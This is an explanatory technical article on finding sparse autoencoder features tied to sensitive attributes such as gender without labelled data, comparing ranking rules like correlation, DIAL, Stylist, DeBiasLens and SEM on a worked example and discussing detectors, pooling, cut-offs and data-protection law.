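# Identifying sparse autoencoder features tied to sensitive attributes without labelled data

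## What the task is and why labels are missing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger model as a combination of a few units, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge or insecure computer code, and some respond to characteristics of people, such as gender, race or age. To test whether a model depends on those characteristics, researchers first have to find the features that respond to them. The obvious way is to compare how strongly each feature activates for people whose gender, race or age is recorded. Often no such record exists, so some researchers use an existing model to predict the characteristic, then look for features whose activation rises and falls with the prediction.

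An auditor might have an image-text model, an SAE with 16,384 features and a million photographs without gender labels, and want to find the features that track gender. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE of that size on the output of CLIP ViT-B/16, a widely used image-text model from OpenAI, using about 37 million images. The SAE's features are numbered but not named. Feature 9,041 might respond to women, to long hair or to wedding photographs. Looking through the images that most strongly activate each feature would take about 270 hours at a minute per feature, and the auditor would probably still miss features that follow gender only loosely.

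### Inside the SAE

CLIP turns each photograph into a vector $x$ of 512 numbers. In the notation of Bărbălau and colleagues, the SAE's first layer, the encoder, computes

$$z = (x - b_D)E + b_E, \qquad \hat z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(z),$$

and its second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat x = \hat z D + b_D.$$

$E$ and $D$ are tables of learned weights, and $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned offsets. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

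Each feature therefore has two values on any photograph: the preactivation, which is its entry in $z$ before the threshold, and the activation, which is its entry in $\hat z$ after it. With a threshold of 0.5, preactivations of 0.4 and 0.9 become activations of 0 and 0.9. The difference matters to the auditor because most activations are exactly zero, while a feature's preactivation still varies across the photographs where its activation is zero.

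Each feature also has two vectors. Its encoder weight, a column of $E$, works as a template. Apart from the offsets, the preactivation is the cosine similarity between the photograph and this template, scaled by their lengths. Its decoder direction, a row of $D$, is the vector that the feature contributes to the rebuilt $\hat x$ when it fires. The two vectors can point in different directions, and researchers disagree about which to treat as "the" feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, uses the decoder direction. Bărbălau and colleagues argue that encoder weights work better for removing an attribute.

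Sparsity comes from training. Templeton and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_x\Big[\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2\Big],$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second puts a price, $\lambda$, on every unit of activation, so the cheapest solution describes each input with few features. (JumpReLU SAEs can use other penalties to the same end.) Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 fired on a given token, a word or piece of a word.

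That formula contains no term for gender. An SAE learns a gender feature only if it helps reconstruct the input with few active features, and even then there is no guarantee of a single clean feature. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that SAEs learn features closer to "human + male" and "human + female", with hair and eyes mixed in. An auditor should therefore expect a few features that each mix gender with other attributes.

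### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned pictures so that the vectors for a picture and its caption are close together. Both encoders produce vectors of length one in the same space. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) explains that this makes cosine similarities directly comparable across pairs of pictures and phrases.

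Zero-shot classification, meaning classification with no training on the task, follows almost for free. The auditor writes one prompt per class, "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", encodes both, and measures how close the photograph $x$ lies to each prompt vector $t_c$. A softmax converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s\cos(x,t_c))}{\sum_{c'}\exp(s\cos(x,t_{c'}))}.$$

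The scale $s$ is about 100 in the released CLIP models, so a photograph with similarity 0.24 to one prompt and 0.27 to the other gets a probability of 95% for the second class. Small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability, so the auditor cannot take 95% to mean that CLIP is right 19 times in 20.

A model used in this way is a detector, and its output for one photograph and one attribute is the attribute score. Applying a threshold to the scores gives pseudo-labels, which are used in place of human labels. The detector can be CLIP, a separate face classifier or, for text, a language model. Using CLIP is circular in the opening case, because CLIP is also the model under audit. If it places photographs of building sites nearer to "man" regardless of who is in them, features for hard hats will look like features for gender.

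### Whose gender?

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic that a system should not improperly depend on. This definition does not specify who determines a person's attribute. People can report it themselves, an annotator can record an impression from a photograph, or a machine can infer it, usually after learning from annotators' impressions. These methods can give different answers for the same person.

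Whether an audit needs perceived or self-reported gender depends on its question. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, apply to gender a point first made about race: perceived race matters in racial profiling, while public health statistics need self-reported race. They note that face analysis software in practice reduces gender to how a person presents. Such software is at least meant to measure what an auditor needs when asking whether CLIP treats people who look like women differently, but the auditor can't learn from it how the model treats transgender people.

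Dong and Wang go further and hold that every machine prediction of gender is illegitimate to some degree, because it restricts people's capacity to determine their own gender. They still accept predictions for measuring aggregate discrimination against women, if there is no other reasonable way to do it and the user minimizes the harm. They also argue that a researcher who uses hair length as a proxy for gender has built a gender predictor, whatever the variable is called. The same applies to an SAE feature that somebody has picked out as "the female feature".

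The human labels that researchers use to check these methods are impressions too. CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, and FairFace, a set of over 100,000 face images balanced by demographic group, both got their gender labels from annotators, so a method that agrees with those labels agrees with how the annotators perceived each person. Sometimes the labels are even less direct. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes an earlier audit of CLIP that took gender from the masculine or feminine words in each picture's caption.

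### Why nobody has the labels

Papers most readily cite privacy law as the reason labels are missing. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the current rule for bias testing to the AI Act as Article 4a. Providers of high-risk AI systems may process special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. The article extends this permission to deployers and other providers, but doesn't require them to use it.

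The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. A label-free method that worked would therefore weaken a firm's case for collecting labels. Privacy law might still apply to the firm, because a machine's guess about somebody's race may itself be personal data. A legal specialist interviewed for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) said it was an open question under some laws whether firms must disclose inferred data to users who request their records.

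Those interviews, with 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, also show that the legal obstacles differ by attribute. Gender and age are not special categories, and virtually every company that collected its own data had both. Race data was missing, and one product manager said that after each assessment people ask, "Where's race?" The legal obstacle is therefore comparatively low for gender, the attribute in the opening case, so success with gender is little evidence that a method will work for attributes whose labels are hardest to get.

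Rules on collecting demographic data differ widely between countries. France collects no racial statistics, as Dong and Wang note. In the United States, lenders must record demographic data for mortgages, but the law nearly bars them from doing so for other credit products. For those products, they estimate race from surname and address, and according to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) they still lack established methods for most other attributes.

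Even where the law permits asking about sensitive attributes, people may not answer. Practitioners described to Andrus and colleagues optional surveys in American finance with extremely low response rates, and social media users who suspected the company would use their answers to decide what to show them. Better data sometimes cost too much or took too long, and some firms feared that documenting a disparity without a plan to fix it would invite a lawsuit. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) also cites inconsistent records, and concludes that most institutions that run audits do so without complete demographic data.

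The auditor with a million photographs probably lacks labels because the photographs were scraped from the web, where they had captions at best. To ask the people in them for their gender, or for their consent, the auditor would first have to find those people.

Fairness researchers worked on this problem well before anyone applied SAEs to it. In *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022) use ordinary variables that correlate with the missing attribute as stand-ins for it, and train a classifier whose predictions do not correlate with them. They also derive a limit on how strongly the predictions can still correlate with the attribute itself. If a stand-in correlates at 0.9 with the attribute and the predictions have zero correlation with the stand-in, the predictions can still correlate with the attribute at up to 0.44 in either direction. With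 a stand-in at 0.7, the limit rises to 0.71, so the method gives little protection. In *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu and Wang (2022) argue that strong stand-ins are often unavailable, and estimate the attribute with a generative model instead. Detectors are attractive because they could be much better stand-ins than variables such as marital status.

### What "without labels" can mean

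Papers use the phrase for several different steps, and many deserve it at only one of them.

Almost all SAEs are trained without attribute labels, because their loss doesn't use them. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) emphasise this about their own SAEs, which they train on face images or captions. But to find the relevant features, they look for units that are active on at least 90% of the images from one group and on less than 90% of the images from every other group. They acknowledge that this step requires labels, since they need to know each image's group to calculate these percentages.

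Other work ranks features without labelling the photographs. A face classifier scores the million photographs, and the auditor ranks the features by how closely they follow the scores. The classifier itself, however, learned from faces that somebody had labelled. Text prompts avoid this dependence because CLIP learned from captions, without a dedicated set of gender labels. Bărbălau and colleagues test such a ranking by correlating each feature's preactivations with CLIP's similarity to prompts for "male" and "female". Their full method still needs gender labels, because it uses a classifier fitted to them to combine the selected features into a single gender axis.

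An auditor can also select features without data about people. Language models can write short descriptions of what makes each SAE feature fire. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses a language model to pick the descriptions related to a user's gender. The model is instructed to accept explicit signs, such as pronouns, gendered names and titles, and to drop weak or indirect associations. The resulting list is short and readable, but it leaves out any feature that tracks gender through occupation or hobbies, and an auditor may care about those most.

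Researchers nearly always use labels for evaluation, even when they select features without them. An and colleagues and Bărbălau and colleagues both measure success on datasets with annotated gender, regardless of how they choose their features.

### What the ranking is for, and how researchers score it

In an audit, a person inspects the top of the list to learn what the model represents, and a few wrong entries do little harm beyond wasting time. Wrong entries do more harm in removal. An and colleagues set the chosen features to zero, decode, and blend the result with the original vector, so if one of those features represents hair colour, information about hair colour is removed too. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations and checks whether the output shifts towards the attribute.

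Most image experiments measure removal through retrieval. The researcher gives CLIP a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a CEO", takes the closest few hundred pictures, and compares each group's share among them, $p_g$, with a target share, $q_g$. Two summaries recur:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_g p_g\ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}, \qquad \mathrm{MaxSkew}=\max_g \ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}.$$

KL divergence adds up the mismatch over all groups, and MaxSkew measures only the most over-represented one. Both are zero when the shares match the target. If 70% of the retrieved pictures show men and the target is half, the KL divergence is 0.08 and MaxSkew is 0.34. An and colleagues measure a similar MaxSkew of 0.335 for gender in unmodified CLIP on prompts about occupations.

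Scores from different papers are not always comparable. An and colleagues compare the top 1,000 pictures with equal shares for every group, while Bărbălau and colleagues compare the top 500 with each group's share in the dataset. Both measures can also understate a serious failure when there are many groups. If one of seven equally common racial groups is missing from the results and the other six split its share, each measure is only 0.15.

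To calculate a classifier's worst-group accuracy, the researcher divides the test set by both class and attribute, for example into blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women, and reports the accuracy for the group with the lowest score. A hair-colour classifier can be right 95% of the time overall and still fail on most blond men if the data contain few of them. Bărbălau and colleagues use a related metric, worst-group ROC-AUC, which measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones and needs no cut-off. Unmodified CLIP scores 0.755 on it for hair colour in CelebA. If removing gender information also removes information about hair colour, this score falls, even when the retrieved pictures are perfectly balanced by gender.

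## How detector scores become a ranking of features

An auditor with an SAE, a detector and a set of unlabelled photographs can produce a ranked list of features in six steps.

1. Collect inputs that show or describe people. A detector that compares "a photo of a man" with "a photo of a woman" also returns a score for a landscape. That score means nothing, so the auditor should remove such pictures first.
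2. Run the detector on every input and store the attribute scores.
3. Run the model and the SAE on the same inputs and store each feature's activation or preactivation. If the SAE encodes every word or image patch separately, pool the results into one number per feature and input.
4. Apply a ranking rule, a formula that turns the scores and activations into one number per feature.
5. Choose a cut-off.
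6. Inspect the features above it, and discard those that respond to something else.

Steps 2 and 3 take nearly all the computing time. The other steps take seconds on stored data, so an auditor can easily try several rules on the same photographs. Published methods differ most in step 4, and the choice made in that step can change the list a great deal.

Suppose the auditor has six photographs, with detector scores for "woman" running from 0.9 down to 0.1, and an SAE with three features:

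| | Score 0.9 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.3 | Score 0.2 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Feature 1's activation rises with the detector score. Feature 2 activates strongly on a single photograph, perhaps because it shows a wedding dress. Feature 3 always activates at the same strength, as a feature for "picture of a person" might. A ranking rule should put feature 1 first and feature 3 last, but several published rules do not on these numbers.

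### Correlation with the score

The most direct rule ranks features by how closely they follow the score. In the version that Bărbălau and colleagues test, the score $s_i$ is the photograph's similarity to a prompt such as "a photo of a female", and feature $j$, with preactivations $z_{ij}$, gets the correlation

$$r_j=\frac{\sum_i (z_{ij}-\bar z_j)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_{ij}-\bar z_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}.$$

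If we treat the activations in the table as preactivations, feature 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with the score and feature 2 has 0.29. Feature 3 never varies, so its correlation is undefined and the auditor can drop it. Feature 2's correlation is low because the formula divides by the feature's spread. Its one large value makes that spread large, but little of the spread corresponds to changes in the score.

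When the score is a raw CLIP similarity, the rule has a simple geometric meaning. The preactivation and the similarity are both linear in the photograph's vector, so the correlation depends only on the feature's encoder weight $e_j$, the prompt's vector $t$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the photographs' vectors:

$$r_j=\frac{e_j^\top\Sigma\,t}{\sqrt{e_j^\top\Sigma\,e_j}\,\sqrt{t^\top\Sigma\,t}}.$$

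This correlation is the cosine between the feature's template and the prompt, after stretching the space along the directions in which the photographs vary most. It doesn't depend on the SAE's threshold, so a feature whose preactivation moves from −3 on men to −1 on women gets a high correlation even if it never fires. Setting that feature's activation to zero would then change nothing. This isn't a problem for Bărbălau and colleagues, who remove an attribute by projecting out encoder weights, but an auditor who plans to switch features off should correlate activations instead.

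A photograph's similarity to one prompt also rises with everything else the two share, including the presence of a person. An auditor can cancel much of this effect by subtracting the photograph's similarity to "a photo of a male" and using the difference as the score. Bărbălau and colleagues describe only scores from separate prompts, and they report that this rule failed to pinpoint the relevant features.

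### Differences in average activation

Other rules start by splitting the photographs into groups. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, let CLIP do the splitting. Their method, DIAL, puts a photograph in the positive group if CLIP matches it to a prompt such as "a photo of a female", and in the negative group if CLIP matches it to the prompt's negation. Each feature then gets the score

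$$S_j=\left(\bar a_j^{+}-\bar a_j^{-}\right)\cos(d_j,t),$$

where $\bar a_j^{+}$ and $\bar a_j^{-}$ are its average activations in the two groups and $d_j$ is its decoder direction.

The formula adapts an earlier one for labelled text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, train a linear probe with weights $P$ to recognise a concept, and score each feature by

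$$I_j=\left(\bar a_j^{+}-\bar a_j^{-}\right)(d_j\cdot P).$$

When the probe runs on the SAE's reconstruction, $I_j$ is feature $j$'s contribution to the gap between the two groups' average probe outputs. The probe's output is then a constant plus the sum of every feature's activation times $d_j\cdot P$, so the gap is exactly the sum of all the $I_j$. A feature with the same average activation in both groups contributes nothing, however often it fires, which eliminates feature 3.

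DIAL uses CLIP to avoid needing labels, replacing the labelled groups with zero-shot groups and the probe with the prompt's vector. The same prompt is therefore used both to form the groups and to compute the cosine in $S_j$, so the cosine is not an independent check on the first factor. If all decoder directions have the same length, $S_j$ is proportional to the feature's contribution to the gap between the groups in similarity to the prompt.

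If the auditor splits the six photographs at 0.5, features 1 and 2 tie with a difference of 3 each, so the cosine decides their order. If it is 0.1 for feature 1 and 0.2 for feature 2, DIAL ranks feature 2 first, although that feature fired on only one of the three photographs. The cosine may add little in practice. Yalavarthi and colleagues got results about as good with the activation difference alone as with the product, while the cosine alone did much worse on several datasets.

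A high score also doesn't show which gender a feature tracks. A feature for men fires less on the women's group, and its direction may point away from the prompt for "female". The score is then the product of two negative numbers, which is positive. The sign of the activation difference shows which group the feature fires on more.

The same paper has a variant, DIAL+, for users who don't know which attribute to look for. It switches off one feature at a time and checks whether CLIP's zero-shot prediction for the main task changes, say from blond to dark hair. It then counts how often each feature causes such a change among photographs that are atypical of their predicted class. A gender feature is counted only if switching it off changes hair-colour predictions, and the count doesn't show that the feature represents gender.

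### Differences in the whole distribution

The Stylist rule compares a feature's full distribution in two groups, so it can find differences even when the average activation is the same. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* to recognise new kinds of object regardless of style. Using images labelled by style, such as paintings and photographs, or satellite pictures from different continents, they measured how much each feature's distribution changed between styles and discarded the features that changed most. Bărbălau and colleagues apply the rule to SAE preactivations, but they keep the features that change most because their groups differ in gender rather than style.

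The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the values in one group to turn them into the values of the other:

$$W_j=\int_0^1\left|Q_j^{+}(u)-Q_j^{-}(u)\right|du,$$

where $Q_j^{+}(u)$ is the value below which a fraction $u$ of the positive group falls, and $Q_j^{-}(u)$ the same for the negative group. For groups of equal size, this amounts to sorting both, pairing lowest with lowest and highest with highest, and averaging the gaps. Feature 1 pairs 2, 3 and 4 with three zeros, for a distance of 3. Feature 2 pairs 0, 0 and 9 with three zeros and also gets 3, so Stylist does not separate them either.

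The Wasserstein distance exceeds the difference in averages only when one group has the higher sorted value at some ranks and the lower value at others. A feature that fires 0, 3 and 6 on women and 3, 3 and 3 on men has equal averages but a distance of 2. Smeu and colleagues think the exact choice of distance may matter little, but they assume that style changes more between their groups than content does. For gender, the equivalent assumption is that the two sets of photographs differ mainly in gender, which is false if the men's group contains most of the building sites.

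Both the average difference and the Wasserstein distance are in the feature's own units. If an SAE had learned feature 2 with activations ten times as large, the feature would score 30 under either rule and rank far above feature 1, but its correlation would still be 0.29. An auditor can avoid this by first dividing each feature's activations by their standard deviation.

### Firing frequency

The 90% rule of An and colleagues, whose method is called DeBiasLens, ignores strength at first. A feature $j$ qualifies for group $g$, with $S_g$ images, if

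$$\sum_{i=1}^{S_g}\mathbb 1\left[a_{ij}\neq 0\right]\ \ge\ \lfloor\tau S_g\rfloor,\qquad \tau=0.9.$$

For each group, the method keeps the feature with the highest average activation among those that qualify for no other group. Excluding features that qualify for several groups is meant to remove those that respond to faces or people in general.

On the six photographs, feature 1 fires on all three high-scoring images and none of the others, so the rule keeps it. The rule rejects feature 2, which fires on only one of the three, and feature 3, which qualifies for both groups. This is the cleanest result of any rule on the example, but the hard threshold can give strange results. A feature that fires on 91% of women and 89% of men passes as specific to women, while one that fires on 89% of women and no men fails. A feature for beards could qualify for men only if at least 90% of the men had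 beards.

### Attribution through a classifier

A linear probe can also rank the features by itself. Bărbălau and colleagues train one to predict gender from all the preactivations together, then rank features by absolute weight $|w_j|$. An advantage of fitting the weights jointly is that a feature that adds no information beyond the others need not get much weight.

Weights are a poor measure of importance, though. A feature with values ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger for the same effect. If the SAE has learned the same gender feature twice, the probe's penalty on large weights splits the weight between the copies, so both rank lower.

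Another problem arises when the probe has no constant term, as in the L2-penalised logistic regression that Bărbălau and colleagues use. On the activations in the table, with a standard penalty (half the sum of squared weights added to the total loss), such a probe gives the three features weights of about 0.94, 0.31 and −0.66. Feature 3 ranks second by absolute weight even though it carries no information about gender, because its activation is constant and the probe uses it in place of the missing term.

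Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine weights with activations. They study diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Their method, DiffLens, trains a small classifier $F$ on the model's internal activity to predict, say, the probability that the image will show a woman. A feature's score on one image is

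$$S_j=(a_j-a'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\left(a'+\alpha(a-a')\right)}{\partial a_j}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $a$ is the vector of the image's SAE activations and $a'$ is a baseline, which DiffLens sets to zero for one model and adapts to the input for another. The integral averages the classifier's sensitivity to the feature along a straight path from the baseline to the image. Sensitivity at the image alone can be misleading, because when the classifier is already 99% certain, a small change barely affects its output, even if the change is to the feature that made it certain. The scores of all the features add up to the difference between the classifier's output at the image and at the baseline. DiffLens sums each feature's scores over images and denoising steps and keeps the features with the largest totals.

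With the probe above as the classifier and a baseline of zero, the totals over the six photographs are about 1.5, 0.4 and −1.6 for features 1, 2 and 3. Sorting by signed value gives the right order, but sorting by absolute value would put the uninformative feature 3 first. Using each feature's average activation as the baseline fixes this, because $a_3-a'_3$ is then zero on every image.

### Text prompts alone

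SEM, short for Sparse Embedding Modulation, needs no photographs at all. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, train an SAE on CLIP's vectors for 8.5 million captions and look for the features that respond to words about the attribute. They write several prompts for each group $c$, such as "a photo of a man", and take each feature's median activation over them, $m_c(j)$. They then compute two percentiles. The general score $G_c(j)$ is the fraction of varied neutral prompts on which the feature's activation is below $m_c(j)$. The specific score $H_c(j)$ is the same fraction for prompts about the other groups. The final score is

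$$B(j)=\max_c\ \min\left(G_c(j),\,H_c(j)\right).$$

Because the specific score is the minimum of the two comparisons, a feature must do well on both to score high. A feature for "person" activates more strongly on prompts about men than on most neutral prompts, but not more strongly than on prompts about women, so its specific score for men is low. The final score is the maximum across groups, so a feature can rank high by being specific to any one group. If a feature scores 0.95 and 0.90 for "man", and 0.40 and 0.05 for "woman", the minimums are 0.90 and 0.05, and the final score is 0.90.

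Percentiles make strong and weak features comparable, but they discard the size of the activations. A feature that fires only on prompts about men, and only at 0.01, gets a perfect score of 1. The rule also measures responses to explicit words, so it may miss a feature that responds to signs of gender in photographs, such as clothing or posture.

### Which rules need true labels

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Attribute information in the original work |
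|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.97 | 0.29 | undefined | CLIP scores |
| DIAL, if cosines are equal and positive | tied first | tied first | last | CLIP pseudo-labels |
| Stylist | 3 | 3 | 0 | Human labels |
| DeBiasLens | kept | dropped | dropped | Human labels |
| Absolute probe weight | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.66 | Human labels |
| DiffLens, baseline of zero | 1.5 | 0.4 | −1.6 | Classifier predictions or prompt words |
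| SEM | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply | Text prompts |

Stylist, DeBiasLens and the probe were designed for true labels, but their formulas need only a group for each input. An auditor can therefore substitute pseudo-labels without changing anything else. DiffLens already works this way. For a model that generates faces without a prompt, Shi and colleagues assign groups with the FairFace classifier. For Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, they take the groups from the words in their prompts, such as "a male old Indian person".

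Of the three rules, the DeBiasLens rule is the most sensitive to detector errors. Suppose a feature fires on every woman and no man, but 12% of the people in the detector's "women" group are men. The feature then fires on only 88% of the group and fails the 90% test. Under the average-difference rule, its score would drop somewhat, but it would probably stay near the top of the ranking.

### Scores or pseudo-labels

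Thresholding the scores allows more ranking rules, but the result then depends on the threshold. If the auditor moves it from 0.5 to 0.75, the photograph with a score of 0.7 changes groups. Feature 1's average difference stays at 3, but Feature 2's falls from 3 to −2.25, so Feature 2 now looks like a feature for men. A single photograph near the threshold can reverse the sign of the difference in this way whenever a feature fires rarely and strongly.

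One remedy is to leave out the uncertain cases and compare only photographs scored above 0.75 with those scored below 0.25. Feature 1 then gets 3.5 and feature 2 gets zero. However, people whom a detector classifies with confidence may look more stereotypically male or female than most, which would raise features for those stereotypes in the ranking.

In the example, correlation separates features 1 and 2 while the average difference doesn't, mostly because correlation divides by the spread. Using continuous scores instead of pseudo-labels contributes less. If the auditor correlates the features with pseudo-labels of 1 and 0, feature 1 still gets 0.93 and feature 2 only 0.45. Continuous scores widen this gap but aren't needed to put the two features in the right order.

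CLIP's softmax pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1, so correlating feature activations with these probabilities is nearly the same as correlating them with pseudo-labels. Raw similarities preserve finer differences between images, but a higher similarity may reflect a clearer photograph rather than a more feminine face. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it gives the same result for the similarity difference and the two-class probability.

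### Pooling over words and patches

CLIP's final output is one vector per photograph, so an SAE trained on it gives one activation per feature for each photograph. Language models produce a vector for every token, and SAEs inside an image model may encode every patch. In these cases each feature has many activations per input, but the detector usually gives one score for the whole text or picture, so the auditor has to reduce each feature's activations to a single value.

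Suppose a biography has 100 tokens. Feature A fires at 10 on one token, "she", and at 0 on the rest, while feature B fires at 0.2 on every token. A ranks higher by maximum activation (10 versus 0.2), but B ranks higher by mean activation (0.2 versus 0.1). Maximum pooling therefore suits attributes that are revealed in one place, such as by a pronoun, while averaging suits cues that run through the whole text, such as style.

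Researchers have made different choices, mostly for purposes other than finding sensitive attributes. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses SAE features to select training data for language models, keeps both the mean and the maximum, separately for the prompt and the solution. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes a third method, which keeps only the $N$ strongest features on each token, sets the others to zero, and sums the result across tokens. Feature B would probably never be in the top $N$, so its total would be zero. Sums also grow with the length of the text. If men's biographies in the sample are longer, even a feature that fires on every token will correlate with gender.

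The auditor can also record only whether a feature fires, or how often. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tracks, for each feature, which texts contain at least one token that activates it. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study of toxic language, runs a sequence of profanities through the SAE and selects the five features with the strongest activations and, separately, the ten that fire on the most tokens. Neither selection compares the profanities with ordinary text, so a feature that fires on everything could rank first by frequency. The group comparisons in DIAL and DeBiasLens address this problem.

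Averaging before the SAE gives a different result from averaging after it, and can erase brief cues. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages the language model's activations over a span of text and encodes the average, so that one set of features describes the whole span. Suppose a feature fires when its preactivation is above zero, and its preactivation is 10 on "she" and −1 on the other 99 tokens. Encoding each token and then averaging gives an activation of 0.1. Encoding the averaged vector gives a preactivation of −0.89, so the feature doesn't fire. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which looks for age, gender and accent in speech, encodes every short frame of sound separately, whereas the same team's earlier work encoded an average over the utterance.

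Diffusion models add a further dimension, since the same feature can fire at many denoising steps. DiffLens sums over all of them.

### More than two groups

The rules differ more for race or age. FairFace has seven racial groups, and Stylist averages the Wasserstein distance over all 21 pairs. A feature that separates one group from each of the other six by a distance of 1 differs on only 6 pairs and scores 0.29. A feature that separates three groups from the other four by the same distance differs on 12 pairs and scores 0.57. Averaging therefore ranks features that divide the groups broadly above those specific to one group. To find the specific ones, an auditor can compare each group with the rest and take the largest result.

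DeBiasLens goes to the other extreme and discards any feature that qualifies for more than one group. If a feature fires on nearly every face in FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups, the rule removes it from both. SEM is more lenient. Suppose such a feature responds about equally to prompts about these two groups and not to prompts about the other five. Its response to a prompt about one of the two groups is then typically stronger than its response to every prompt about the other five groups and to about half the prompts about the similar group, which gives it a specific score of roughly 0.92.

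DIAL ranks features separately for each group and merges the selected sets. Correlation likewise gives one ranking per prompt, and the auditor has to decide how to combine the rankings. For age, a detector may return a number of years, which suits correlation because the number preserves the order of ages. But the activation of a feature for middle age rises and then falls with age, so its correlation with years could be close to zero, while a comparison of age groups would find it.

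After ranking the features, Bărbălau and colleagues use a single gender axis, which they acknowledge has no equivalent yet for attributes with more than two values.

### Where to stop

The simplest cut-off is a fixed number of features. Bărbălau and colleagues keep 16, Shi and colleagues keep 30, and An and colleagues keep one per group. None of these numbers follows from theory. Karvonen and colleagues call the choice an open problem, because nobody knows how many features a good SAE should have for a concept. They raised the number until they could see significant differences between SAEs, and larger models needed more features. That is a reasonable way to compare SAEs, but an auditor can't use it to determine where in the ranking the gender features end.

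Some evidence suggests that the exact number of features matters little. Shi and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 features and balanced the gender of generated faces almost equally well each time. An and colleagues found that switching off the top feature for each group had about the same effect as switching off all the features that qualified. Both results concern removal, and a longer list may still turn up features worth knowing about in an audit.

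DIAL adapts the number to the attribute. It sorts features by $|S_j|$ and keeps the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}|S_{(j)}|\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{j}|S_{(j)}|.$$

The list is short when the SAE concentrates an attribute in a few features and longer when the attribute is diffuse. Yalavarthi and colleagues found that this variable length worked better than a fixed $k$. But the total includes every feature, and thousands of tiny scores can add up. Suppose ten features score 1 each and 4,000 others score 0.0025 each, for a total of 20. With $\alpha=0.3$, DIAL keeps six features. With $\alpha=0.7$, it keeps all ten strong features and 1,600 of the weak ones, more than three times the number of dimensions in a 512-dimensional CLIP vector. DIAL gives less weight to selected features that point away from the set's average direction and drops those with the lowest weights, which limits the harm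 from selecting so many weak features.

The values that Yalavarthi and colleagues use range from 0.1 for images of skin lesions to 0.75 for one model on photographs of birds. For celebrity faces, where the unwanted attribute is gender, they use 0.3. They choose these values without labels, by searching for the settings that leave the cleaned images as close to the "male" prompt as to the "female" prompt. The search therefore also uses CLIP to measure whether the result is good enough. If CLIP does not separate gender from hair length, the search will favour settings that remove information about hair length too.

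SEM avoids a cut-off by adjusting every feature a little or a lot. Guimard and colleagues compute a second percentile, $C(j)$, for how strongly the feature responds to the user's query compared with neutral prompts, and multiply the activation by

$$M(j)=\left(1+C(j)-B(j)\right)^2.$$

The method keeps a share $M(j)$ of each feature's original activation and replaces the remaining $1-M(j)$ with the feature's median activation on neutral prompts. A feature with $B=0.9$ and $C=0.2$ keeps 9% of its original activation, while one with $B=0.9$ and $C=0.9$ keeps all of it because it may be essential to the query. This works well for editing, but an auditor who wants a list of features to read still has to choose a cutoff.

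### Inspecting the top features

The last step is to find out what the selected features respond to. For images, the auditor looks at the photographs that activate each feature most. For text, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* recommends reading the activating tokens in context, because the same word can activate a feature in one sense and not in another.

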